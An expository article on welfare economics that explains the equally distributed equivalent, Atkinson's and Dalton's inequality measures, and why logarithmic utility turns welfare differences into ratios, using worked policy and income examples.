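# Equality-equivalent welfare under logarithmic utility: Atkinson's measure as a relative criterion for comparing policies

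## Choosing between policies whose results are uncertain

Welfare economics compares public policies by how good their results are for the people who live with them. Economists in the field usually imagine a planner, who may be a real government or hypothetical, choosing from a list of feasible policies. The planner has to compare spreads of results, because a policy's results can vary between people and between possible futures. A tax reform leaves some households with more than others, and a flood defence is worth a great deal if the river rises and very little if it stays low.

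In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson, building on older ideas about utility and averaging, proposed replacing a spread of incomes with its equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the single income that, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good as the actual spread. The method applies to spreads of outcomes, where an outcome is the positive quantity a person receives in a possible future, usually annual consumption or income.

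### Two policies, two futures

Suppose that a country faces two equally likely futures, one poor and one rich, and that its planner must commit to policy P or policy Q before learning which future will come. Within each future everyone receives the same amount. In thousands per head, the policies give:

| | Poor future | Rich future | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 8 | 130 | 69 |
| Policy Q | 10 | 110 | 60 |

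Q is better by 2 in the poor future and P is better by 20 in the rich one, so neither policy dominates the other. A dominant policy would be at least as good in both futures and better in one of them, and the planner could choose it without further thought. Charles Manski uses a choice of this kind in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* to show that a planner who does not know which future is coming cannot maximise welfare, because the best policy differs between the two. The planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose, and people disagree about what counts as reasonable.

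If the planner can assign probabilities to the futures, an obvious criterion is the mean. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, calculates it by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results. P has the higher mean, 69 against 60. But this criterion counts P's extra 20 in the rich future as ten times as important as Q's extra 2 in the poor one, even though the 20 would go to people who already have 110 and the 2 to people living on 8. HM Treasury also accepts that an option with high rewards and high risk may be poor value for decision makers who are particularly averse to risk.

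### Utility and the cost of a spread

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described the same problem with gambles in 1738. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, so anyone who goes by the mean should buy it. Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, because each further ducat is worth less to a person than the one before. Economists now call this principle diminishing marginal utility. It also underlies HM Treasury's statement that an extra £1,000 is more valuable to a low-income household than to a high-income one.

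A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If marginal utility diminishes, the function's graph is concave, meaning that it keeps rising but gets flatter. For example, if utility is the square root of the outcome, outcomes of 1, 4 and 9 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3. Raising utility from 1 to 2 then takes 3 more units of the outcome, while raising it from 2 to 3 takes 5 more.

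Expected utility is then the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

expected utility = p₁ × U(x₁) + p₂ × U(x₂) + …

Here the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and U is the utility function. If U is the square root of wealth, the formula gives the same answers as Bernoulli. A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats should keep his money, because his utility is about 95 if he does and his expected utility is about 71 if he buys the ticket. A man with a million ducats should buy it, though only just, because his expected utility is roughly 1,000.5 if he buys, compared with a utility of 1,000 if he declines.

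Choosing the option with the highest expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, though some people contest it. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges, one of which concerns risk aversion.

Bernoulli's example is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which says that when a utility function is concave, the average of the utilities is never higher than the utility of the average. If utility is the square root of the amount received, an even chance of 1 or 49 has possible utilities of 1 and 7, which average 4. The mean amount is 25, and receiving it for certain gives a utility of 5, so the certain 25 is better than the gamble. A certain 16 also gives a utility of 4, so it is exactly as good as the gamble, which makes 16 the EDE of this spread. With a straight-line utility function,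 the gamble is as good as receiving its mean for certain, and expected utility ranks policies just as the mean does.

Jensen's inequality compares a spread of outcomes with its own mean, so it cannot by itself determine the choice between P and Q, which have different means. P has the higher mean and the wider spread. Under square-root utility, P has the higher expected utility, 7.12 against 6.83. The function minus one divided by the outcome flattens much faster. Its values are all negative, but they still rise as the outcome rises. Under this function, P averages −0.066 and Q averages −0.055, so Q is the better choice. Both functions are concave and consistent with Bernoulli's principle, but they lead to opposite choices.

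### Why the size of a utility gap means nothing by itself

P led by 0.29 in the first of those comparisons, and Q led by 0.012 in the second. These two figures are no reason to think that P's lead was bigger.

The outcomes above are in thousands. If the planner counts single units of currency, so that 8 becomes 8,000 and 130 becomes 130,000, every square root grows by a factor of about 31.6 and P's lead goes from 0.29 to 9.2, but the ranking of the policies stays the same. Multiplying any utility function by a positive number, or adding any number to it, never changes which policy has the higher expected utility. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the temperature readings in two cities but not which city has the higher average.

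Other changes to the utilities can reverse the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, which keeps them in the same order, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The walker therefore needs to know the relative spacing of the outcomes as well as their order, that is, how the step from wet to encumbered compares with the step from encumbered to free. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

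Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, study planners who rank policies by a quantile of utility, such as the median or the tenth percentile. This requires only the order of the outcomes, not their spacing. Between P and Q, such a planner chooses Q if the quantile is in the lower half of the spread and P if it is in the upper half. But a planner who looks at one quantile ignores how much is gained or lost elsewhere in the spread. Averaging takes account of those amounts, so it needs the spacing.

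For a planner who averages, only the ranking has meaning. Someone who reads that a reform "raised welfare by 0.03" learns that welfare rose, but not whether the gain was trivial or enormous. To show the size of the gain, the figure has to be converted into something with a unit. Robert Lucas's 2003 lecture *Macroeconomic Priorities* sets out one standard method. If a consumer prefers policy B to policy A, the welfare gain from moving to B is the percentage by which consumption under A would have to rise for the consumer to find A just as good. Lucas recommends this method partly because it has "comprehensible units".

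The same conversion works for P and Q. Under square-root utility, Q's outcomes would have to be 8.7% higher in both futures for Q to match P. Under the reciprocal function, P's outcomes would have to be 21.6% higher to match Q. These percentages stay the same however the planner rescales utility. As a share of consumption, Q's lead of 0.012 under the reciprocal function is more than twice as large as P's lead of 0.29 under square-root utility, although the raw gaps gave the opposite impression.

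### People in place of futures

The same arithmetic applies to a single certain future in which half the population receives 8 and the other half 130. The planner can average utility over people, using population shares in place of probabilities. A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one number for how good the whole situation is, and a utilitarian welfare function does this by averaging utility.

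*Introduction to inequality and risk* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2012) describes how closely research on inequality and research on risk have developed together. Atkinson's article on income inequality appeared in the same 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* as an article on risk by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. Apart from their economic interpretations, the two articles' tests for comparing spreads with equal means are equivalent. This was not wholly a coincidence, since Atkinson had drawn on the risk literature of the time, according to *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021).

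A concave utility function expresses aversion to risk when the spread is over possible futures, and aversion to inequality when it is over people. To apply Jensen's example to people, suppose one person has 1 and another has 49. Moving 5 from the richer to the poorer leaves them with 6 and 44. The mean is still 25, but average utility rises from 4 to about 4.5. An insurance contract that moves 5 from a person's rich future to their poor one raises their expected utility by the same amount.

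It is unclear whose utility the planner is averaging. When one person faces several possible futures, utility can simply represent that person's preferences. Averaging over people requires the planner to compare one person's utility with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no clear way to do this if utility only represents preferences, because no single set of preferences spans both people. Economists working on inequality mostly avoid the problem by having the planner apply one function to everyone's income. Gajdos and Weymark note that it need not be anyone's actual utility function. For Creedy, the welfare function in Atkinson's measure expresses an independent judge's evaluation, and he warns that the usual phrase "social welfare" is misleading for that reason. On this reading, inequality aversion is a value judgement that the judge ought to state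 openly, rather than a fact about how much people enjoy their money.

So risk and inequality are alike mathematically, but whether that likeness matters ethically is disputed. Manski and Mullahy, whose own method depends on the shared mathematics, still see a "profound substantive difference" between one person's possible futures and a population of different people. In the survey reported in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

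Gajdos and Weymark give a test for comparing spreads of outcomes whose means differ. It ranks the population from poorest to richest (or the futures from worst to best) and adds up the outcomes in that order, dividing each running total by the size of the whole population. Every planner whose utility function is rising and concave will judge one spread at least as good as another if and only if the first spread's running total is never lower. After the poorer half, the running total is 4 for P and 5 for Q, but at the end it is 69 for P and 60 for Q. Neither policy passes the test against the other, so two planners who both accept diminishing marginal utility can disagree about which to adopt if they differ on how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer.

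## The equally distributed equivalent and Atkinson's index

The equally distributed equivalent gives average utility a unit by converting it back into an amount of the outcome. To find it, the planner:

1. works out the utility of each outcome;
2. averages those utilities, weighting each by its probability or population share;
3. finds the single outcome whose utility equals the average.

In symbols:

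EDE = U⁻¹(p₁ × U(x₁) + p₂ × U(x₂) + …)

Here U⁻¹ is the inverse of the utility function, which turns a utility back into the outcome that has it. If utility is the square root, the inverse is squaring. P's outcomes of 8 and 130 have utilities of about 2.83 and 11.40, and squaring the average of those utilities gives 50.6. Giving everyone 50.6 in both futures would be as good as P, so P's EDE is 50.6. Q's EDE is 46.6.

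Utility rises with the outcome, so average utility and the EDE rank policies identically. But the EDE is in thousands per head, like the outcomes, and rescaling utility does not affect it. Take the even chance of 1 or 49, whose EDE is 16 under square-root utility. If the planner triples every utility and adds 10, the two outcomes have utilities of 13 and 31, which average 22. The outcome with a utility of 22 on the new scale is still 16.

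When the spread is over one person's possible futures, economists call the same quantity the certainty equivalent. The mean minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the most the person would give up on average to remove the risk. For the gamble on 1 or 49, it is 25 − 16 = 9. John Pratt in 1964 and Kenneth Arrow in 1965 showed how this premium depends on the curvature of the utility function.

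### Dalton's ratio of welfares

The idea of measuring inequality by the welfare it costs is fifty years older than Atkinson's paper. Hugh Dalton, a British economist who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall over farmland. A farmer cares about rain because of the crop, and Dalton thought that an economist should care about the spread of incomes because of "the resulting loss of potential economic welfare". Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, therefore defined inequality as the total welfare that equal sharing would produce divided by the total welfare that people actually have. Later writers usually turn the ratio over and subtract it from one:

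Dalton's measure = 1 − (average utility ÷ utility of the mean)

For two people with incomes of 1 and 49 and square-root utility, Dalton's measure of inequality is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. A second pair, four times as rich, with 4 and 196, also scores 0.2. Adding 10 to every utility changes the scores to 0.07 for the poorer pair and 0.10 for the richer pair. Subtracting 2 from the original utilities instead gives 0.33 and 0.25. Which pair counts as more unequal therefore depends on a constant that has no bearing on which policy is better. Schwartz and Winship argue in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that Dalton's ratio makes sense only if welfare has a true zero, as length and weight do.

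Dalton was aware of at least part of this. One of his two example formulas set welfare equal to the logarithm of income plus a constant. He removed the constant by assuming that welfare is zero at an income of one unit, but admitted that the income at which welfare really is zero is hard to estimate. He also noticed a simpler measure without a constant, the arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean, but dismissed it in a footnote as "distinct, and inferior". He objected that a proportional rise in all incomes leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas it reduces inequality under his own definition. Atkinson later built his index on that invariance to proportional changes.

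The lasting part of Dalton's article was the principle of transfers, a test for measures of inequality. It requires that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduce inequality if it is smaller than the gap between their incomes, and leave inequality unchanged if it equals the gap, because the two then swap incomes. Dalton's welfare ratio was less well received. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini replied in 1921 that he and his colleagues were measuring the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. In 1933 the economist Dwight Yntema, quoted in *Gini vs. Dalton* (Brandolini, 2015), objected that Dalton needed to know how welfare depends on income and had to assume that this relation is the same for everyone. According to *Welfare, state, and values* (Hauser, 2023), economists then neglected the whole approach for almost five decades.

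### Kolm, Atkinson and the Lorenz curve

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm published the equally distributed equivalent in 1969, and Atkinson arrived at it independently. He learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. Both men compared incomes where Dalton had compared utilities:

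Atkinson index = 1 − (EDE ÷ mean)

For the pair with incomes of 1 and 49, the index is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36, and adding a constant to utility doesn't change it. The two people could lose 36% of their joint income and be no worse off on balance if they shared the rest equally. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, interprets an index of 0.162 as a welfare loss of 16.2%. That is correct if welfare means the EDE, but not if it means average utility, because percentage changes in average utility depend on where its zero is set.

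Atkinson's second change was to replace Dalton's sum of individual welfare with a function that applies directly to incomes and expresses the planner's own judgement. Aaberge and colleagues think Gini would have welcomed this change had he lived to read the paper. It meets Yntema's objection, but the planner now has to defend the function on ethical grounds.

In *On the measurement of inequality*, Atkinson (1970) first asked which income distributions a planner can rank without choosing a particular utility function. His answer uses the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the population. If two distributions have the same mean, every planner with a rising and concave utility function will judge the first at least as good as the second if and only if the first Lorenz curve is nowhere lower than the second. This condition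 is met exactly when a series of Dalton's transfers from richer to poorer could turn the second distribution into the first. The running-totals test that P and Q failed is a later extension of this result to distributions with different means.

Comparing Lorenz curves often fails to rank two income distributions. Schwartz and Winship drew the curves for twelve countries around 1950, using data collected by Simon Kuznets. Britain's curve lay above Mexico's throughout. For example, the poorest 60% of people received 33% of all income in Britain and 21% in Mexico. But the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs of countries, and a planner has to choose a function to rank those pairs.

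### Why only powers and the logarithm remain

Atkinson narrowed the choice by also requiring scale invariance, which means that the index stays the same if every income is multiplied by the same factor. Brandolini illustrates this with two cities from Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities*. In Anastasia, five equally large classes earn 50, 70, 80, 80 and 100 ducats, and in Zobeide each class earns 50% more. A scale-invariant index has the same value for both cities, although the gap between the top and bottom incomes is 50 ducats in Anastasia and 75 in Zobeide.

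Together with averaging, this condition almost fixes the utility function. *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability* (Fine, 2019) gives a short derivation. Multiplying all incomes by t also multiplies the mean by t, so the index stays the same only if the EDE is multiplied by t too. Two equally good distributions must then remain equally good when all incomes in both are multiplied by t.

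Now consider a planner who weighs a small gain for a person with income x against a small loss for a person with income y. The terms on which the planner will trade one for the other depend on the ratio of their marginal utilities, U′(x) ÷ U′(y). If equally good distributions are to stay equally good, this ratio has to survive the multiplication:

U′(tx) ÷ U′(ty) = U′(x) ÷ U′(y), for every t

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives:

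x × U″(x) ÷ U′(x) = y × U″(y) ÷ U′(y)

The left side contains only x and the right side only y, and the equation holds for any pair of incomes. Both sides must therefore equal the same constant. Call it −ε. Marginal utility is then proportional to x to the power −ε, and integrating gives the utility function itself, up to the scale and constant that never matter:

U(x) = x^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), if ε is not 1

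U(x) = log x, if ε = 1

In the theory of risk, ε is the Pratt–Arrow coefficient of relative risk aversion, and these are the functions for which it is the same at every level of wealth. Atkinson reinterpreted it as inequality aversion. With n people, the three steps for finding the EDE give:

EDE = [(x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1 the formula gives way to the geometric mean.

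The square-root and reciprocal utility functions, which gave different rankings of P and Q, belong to this family, with ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 respectively. Scale invariance also explains why the ratio of P's EDE to Q's under square-root utility, 50.6 to 46.6, matches the 8.7% found earlier by Lucas's method. Raising all of Q's outcomes by 8.7% raises its EDE by 8.7%. With a utility function outside the family, the two percentages could differ.

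Creedy retells a thought experiment of Atkinson's that gives ε a more practical meaning. A planner takes a dollar from one person and carries it in a leaky bucket to another who has half as much. For the transfer to be worth making, at least 87 cents must arrive if ε = 0.2, 50 cents if ε = 1, and 25 cents if ε = 2. At ε = 0 the planner tolerates no leak, because a dollar counts the same whoever has it.

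The two policies look like this at different values of ε:

| ε | EDE of P | EDE of Q | Index for P | Index for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 15.1 | 18.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Very large | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

At ε = 0 the EDE is the mean. As ε grows, the lowest outcome dominates the sum, and in the limit the EDE equals that outcome, so the planner considers only the poor future. P is the better policy when ε is below about 0.89, and Q is better when it is above.

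Q has the lower index in every row with ε above zero. Its Lorenz curve is higher than P's, since the poor future accounts for 8.3% of Q's total and only 5.8% of P's, and so no choice of ε could make P the more equal of the two. With real countries ε often does decide the matter. When Atkinson applied his index to international data, the ranking of countries changed substantially with the value he used. The figures that Schwartz and Winship calculated for the United States and India show how this happens:

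| ε | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The richest 5% of people received a third of all income in India and a fifth in the United States, which makes India look more unequal when ε is low. But the poorest fifth received 7.8% in India and 4.8% in the United States, and a high ε gives most of the weight to the poorest. The ranking switches at an ε of roughly 1.75.

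### Size multiplied by equality

Rearranging the definition of the index splits the EDE into two factors:

EDE = mean × (1 − Atkinson index)

The EDE is the mean multiplied by one minus the index. Economists often call this second factor equality, and it measures the share of the mean's value that remains after accounting for inequality. A given percentage change in either factor has the same effect on the EDE. Moving from Q to P raises the mean by 15%. At ε = 0.5, the move lowers equality by 5.5%, and the EDE rises by 8.7%. At ε = 2, it lowers equality by 28.5%, far more than the higher mean can offset, and the EDE falls by 18%.

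The same arithmetic shows how much mean income would have to rise to offset an increase in the index. If a country's index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, equality falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so mean income would have to be about 7% higher to compensate. Creedy, who uses this example, gives 6.67%, the proportional fall in equality, which is close to the exact 7.14%. He also suggests picturing an index value as a division of income between very few people. At ε = 0.5, two people would have an index of 0.25 if one of them held 93% of their joint income.

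Size and equality could be separated in other ways, such as dividing the mean by the Gini coefficient or multiplying it by some other number between 0 and 1. *Tax Salience* (Craig and Sher 2026) shows that EDE ÷ mean is the only measure of equality with two properties: multiplying it by the mean ranks distributions exactly as average utility does, and it equals 1 when everyone has the same amount. By the first property, the product of equality and the mean must rise and fall with the EDE. By the second, when everyone has the same amount, the product is that amount, which is also the EDE. Since the product depends only on the EDE and equals it at every equal distribution, the two must be equal for every distribution. The proof takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't help in choosing ε.

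Craig and Sher use the split to study taxes that people only half notice. In their model, people earn less when they are more aware of an income tax, so redistribution reduces output more. If the government sets the best tax rate for each level of awareness, greater awareness always lowers equality, but it can raise or lower the size factor. Average utility alone would have shown only that welfare falls.

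### Whether the index confuses a fact with a value

A statistician in Gini's tradition may distrust this approach because the index appears to mix the factual question of how widely incomes differ in India with the ethical question of how much anyone should mind. The index goes from 0.19 to 0.48 as ε rises, even though no one's income changes.

Atkinson replied that every index of inequality involves a value judgment, and that his has the merit of making it explicit. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, summarise his position as being that no index is purely "statistical", because each formula gives more weight to the top, the middle or the bottom of the distribution. The Gini coefficient, for example, also equals one minus an EDE divided by the mean, but its welfare function weights people by rank, so that in a population of a hundred the poorest person's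 income counts a hundred times as much as the richest person's. As Atkinson pointed out in 1970, this makes the Gini respond most to transfers among people in the middle of typical distributions, a priority that few of those who quote it have chosen deliberately.

The supposedly neutral measures also rank countries differently. Schwartz and Winship ranked twelve countries from most to least equal and found India eleventh by the Gini coefficient but third by the standard deviation of the logarithm of income. Sweden was fourth by the Gini coefficient and eleventh by the standard deviation of logarithms. On these data, the standard deviation of logarithms gave the same ranking as Atkinson's index with ε at about 1.8, while the Gini ranking was closest to those for ε between 0.55 and 0.95. Choosing one of these formulas for convenience therefore means implicitly choosing a value of ε.

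Some formulas even imply judgements that hardly anyone would defend. In a group of ten people where nine have one dollar each and the tenth has a million, the standard deviation of logarithms (to base 10) is 1.8. If the millionaire gives half the money to one of the others, it rises to 2.28, so by this measure inequality has increased.

This reply is strong against anyone who wants a single number, but weaker against someone who publishes only the full Lorenz curve, which reports shares of income and requires no ε. Brandolini, who worked with Atkinson for many years, grants that Gini's approach captures an objective diversity of incomes that extreme versions of the ethical approach might lose. But he regards facts and values as "inextricably intertwined" in this field, and even a Lorenz curve reflects a decision to look at shares of income instead of amounts.

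Stating ε explicitly also leaves some value judgements unstated. Anyone who uses Atkinson's family of indices has already accepted that welfare is an average in which each person's income counts separately from everyone else's, and that inequality depends only on relative incomes. Dalton rejected the second assumption, and no value of ε can represent his view. In later work, Atkinson complained that economists who reach ethical conclusions typically state a welfare function with little or no justification and seldom consider an alternative.

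## Why logarithmic utility turns welfare differences into ratios

The power formula for utility fails at ε = 1, because it divides by 1 − ε. The logarithm fills the gap. Adding a constant to utility changes nothing, so the planner can subtract 1 ÷ (1 − ε) and write the formula as

U(x) = (x^(1−ε) − 1) ÷ (1 − ε)

As ε approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the natural logarithm of x. For an outcome of 8, the formula gives 2.31 at ε = 0.9, 2.10 at ε = 0.99 and 2.08 at ε = 0.999. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.079.

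Under this function the EDE is the exponential of the average log:

EDE = exp(p₁ × log x₁ + p₂ × log x₂ + …)

This is the geometric mean, which for two equally likely outcomes is the square root of their product. P's EDE is therefore √(8 × 130), or 32.2. The power formula gives 35.5 when ε = 0.9 and 32.6 when ε = 0.99, so the EDE does not jump at ε = 1.

*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of a 1738 paper, derives the same rule by assuming that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. It applies the rule to a fair game in which two players who own 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance. Each will finish with either 50 or 150 ducats. That gamble is worth as much to a player as having √(50 × 150), or about 86.6, ducats for certain, so each loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats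 by agreeing to play. A player who owns 200 ducats and stakes 50 loses the equivalent of only about 6.

Bernoulli defended his assumption by comparing a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has 100,000 half-ducats. He thought a ducat means exactly as much to the first as a half-ducat does to the second. Because the second man is half as rich, this is a substantive claim and not just a change of units. With ε = 2, a half-ducat would mean twice as much to the second man as a ducat does to the first, and the example does not rule this out.

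### From a difference to a ratio

Since the EDE is the exponential of the average log, the average log is the log of the EDE. A difference between two logs is the log of a ratio, so for any policies A and B:

average log under A − average log under B = log(EDE of A ÷ EDE of B)

The average log is 3.502 for Q and 3.473 for P. The difference is 0.028, so Q's EDE is exp(0.028), or 1.028, times P's. The EDEs are 33.2 for Q and 32.2 for P. Q is therefore better by about 2.8%, although its mean is 13% lower.

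The planner can still rescale utility (logs to base 10 would make Q's lead 0.012), but once the planner chooses natural logs, a welfare gap of a given size always corresponds to the same ratio of EDEs. A reform that "raised welfare by 0.03" raised the EDE by about 3%.

The gap can be read directly as a percentage only when it is small. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) tabulate the two scales in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*. A rise of 5% is a log change of 0.049, a rise of 50% is 0.405, and a doubling is 0.693. For larger gaps, the planner has to take the exponential.

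The planner can also compare the policies within each future. Moving from P to Q multiplies the outcome by 1.25 in the poor future and by 0.846 in the rich one, and the geometric mean of these ratios is again 1.028. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states, in a discussion of price indices, that the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios, and that no other form of average has this property. At ε = 2, for instance, the EDE is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). Q's EDE is then 1.216 times P's, but the harmonic mean of the two ratios is 1.009.

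### Equal percentages, equal gains

Because Atkinson's family is scale-invariant, multiplying all outcomes by ten changes neither the ranking of P and Q nor the ratio of their EDEs. Under log utility, the welfare difference also stays the same, with Q leading by 0.028 at either scale. Under the reciprocal function, where ε = 2, Q's lead falls from 0.012 to 0.0012.

A rise of 10% from two starting levels shows the same contrast:

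| Utility function | ε | Gain from 10 to 11 | Gain from 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.488 |
| log x | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| −1/x | 2 | 0.0091 | 0.00091 |

This matters when a planner adds up gains for groups that start from different incomes. Suppose that everyone in one region has an income of 10, everyone in another region of the same size has 100, and the planner can raise incomes by 10% in only one of them. The planner should choose the rich region under square-root utility and the poor one under the reciprocal function, while under log utility the two choices are equally good.

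The log planner is indifferent between equal percentage rises, even when they differ in money. The 10% rise is worth 1 per head in the poor region and 10 per head in the rich one, so the planner counts each unit of money ten times as heavily in the poor region. At ε = 2 each unit counts a hundred times as heavily there, and income in the rich region would have to rise from 100 to 1,100 to match a rise from 10 to 11 in the poor one. No rise in the rich region could match a rise from 10 to 12, because utility is −1/x, which never reaches zero, and the rich region starts only 0.01 below that limit. Dalton wanted a ceiling of this sort. He preferred his second example formula, a constant minus 1/x, because he thought the logarithm let welfare grow too fast at high incomes.

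Only the logarithm makes equal percentages equal gains, and the proof is short. Suppose that multiplying an outcome by t always adds the same amount of utility, h(t), whatever the starting level. Multiplying by s and then by t adds h(s) + h(t). It also multiplies the outcome by st, so

h(st) = h(s) + h(t)

Multiples of the logarithm are the only continuous functions that turn products into sums in this way. Tornqvist and colleagues use the same equation to decide how statisticians should measure relative change. They want successive changes to add up and small changes to agree with ordinary percentages. Ordinary percentages don't add up, since two rises of 5% make a rise of 10.25%. The log change is the only measure that meets both conditions.

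### Averaging ratios

An ordinary percentage difference also depends on which value is the base. In an example from Tornqvist and colleagues, one good costs 200 Finnish marks and another costs 250. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is 20% cheaper than the second. The log change has the same size in both directions, 0.223 from the first to the second and −0.223 from the second to the first.

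For a single comparison this is merely a nuisance, but it becomes serious when the planner averages. Let policy X give 10 in the poor future and 40 in the rich one, with equal probability, and let policy Y give 20 in both:

| | Poor future | Rich future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ÷ Y | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Y ÷ X | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| log(X ÷ Y) | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

If we average the ratios, X and Y each come out 25% better than the other. The average log ratio is zero, so they are equally good under log utility, and both have an EDE of 20.

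The contradiction comes from the changing denominator. When Y is the denominator, both ratios are divided by 20, so averaging them ranks the policies by their means, and X ranks higher, with 25 against 20. When X is the denominator, Y ranks higher because its advantage of 10 in the poor future counts as 100% and its shortfall of 20 in the rich future counts as 50%.

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem. If one price doubles and another halves, averaging the price ratios gives inflation of 25%. If both prices return to their old levels a year later, the average gives another 25%, or 56% over the two years, even though both prices are back where they started. The economist Erwin Diewert notes that the Carli index, which averages ratios this way, fails the "time reversal test" with an upward bias. He finds that when statisticians have prices but no quantities, the Jevons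 index, which takes the geometric mean of the ratios, does best on tests of this kind.

This does not prove that X and Y are equally good. With square-root utility, X has an EDE of 22.5 and is 12.5% better than Y. At ε = 2, it has an EDE of 16 and is 20% worse. Each verdict is self-consistent, because the planner averages first and then takes a single ratio, which becomes its reciprocal when X and Y are swapped. The paradox is therefore a good reason never to average plain ratios, but only a weak reason to prefer ε = 1 to other values.

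A ratio of EDEs is therefore different from the average of people's own ratios. Suppose a reform makes two people with incomes of 10 and 40 swap incomes. The EDE does not change at any ε, so the ratio of EDEs is 1. But one person's income has quadrupled and the other's has fallen by three quarters, so the plain average of their ratios, 4 and 0.25, is 2.125. A ratio of EDEs also need not describe anyone's experience. For example, Q is 2.8% better than P, but its outcome is 25% higher in one future and 15% lower in the other.

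### Lognormal outcomes and the median

With many outcomes, the calculation is simplest if they are lognormal, meaning that their logs follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Let m be the mean of the logs and s² their variance. The average of x^k is then exp(km + k²s²/2). Setting k to 1 − ε and taking the root gives the formula that Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld (2017), in *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent*, use:

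EDE = exp(m + (1 − ε) × s²/2)

At ε = 0 the EDE is mean income. At ε = 1 the second term vanishes and leaves exp(m), which is median income because log income follows a bell curve, whose mean and median are equal. If median income is 30 and s² is 0.4, the mean is 36.6, and the EDE is 30 at ε = 1 and 24.6 at ε = 2.

The formula also implies that a log planner is indifferent to a policy that raises s² and leaves the median unchanged. The policy raises the mean, and at ε = 1 the higher mean exactly offsets the extra inequality. A planner with a lower ε would favor the policy, and one with a higher ε would reject it.

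*The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) derives the Atkinson index for lognormal outcomes as 1 − exp(−ε × s²/2). The index rises with s² at every ε above zero, so the ranking of two lognormal distributions can never reverse as ε changes, unlike the ranking of the United States and India.

Emmerling and colleagues consider the lognormal distribution a good approximation to incomes within most countries, even where the richest few form a long tail. Creedy agrees that it often fits reasonably well but warns that incomes after tax can bunch at the thresholds for benefits. In New Zealand, for example, the public pension produces a large spike near the bottom of the distribution.

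The median is a safe substitute for the geometric mean only when the distribution of log income is roughly symmetric. Incomes of 10, 20 and 40 have a median and geometric mean of 20. If the lowest income falls to 1, the median is still 20 but the geometric mean drops to 9.3.

Emmerling and colleagues cite a global average income of almost $10,000 in 2013 and a median of $2,920. If both figures measured the same kind of income and the distribution were lognormal, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 would be about 0.71. Under logarithmic utility, an equal world could then achieve the same welfare as the actual one with less than a third of its income. Both conditions are doubtful, so this is only a rough figure.

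### The mean log deviation

Inequality has a natural measure of its own on the log scale. The mean log deviation (MLD) is the log of the mean minus the average log:

MLD = log(mean) − average log = log(mean ÷ geometric mean)

It is the log of the ratio that Dalton dismissed in his footnote. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* presents it alongside Atkinson's index. At ε = 1 each can be worked out from the other:

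Atkinson index = 1 − exp(−MLD)

The MLD is 0.761 for P and 0.593 for Q, which gives the indices of 0.53 and 0.45 in the earlier table. For lognormal outcomes, the MLD is s²/2.

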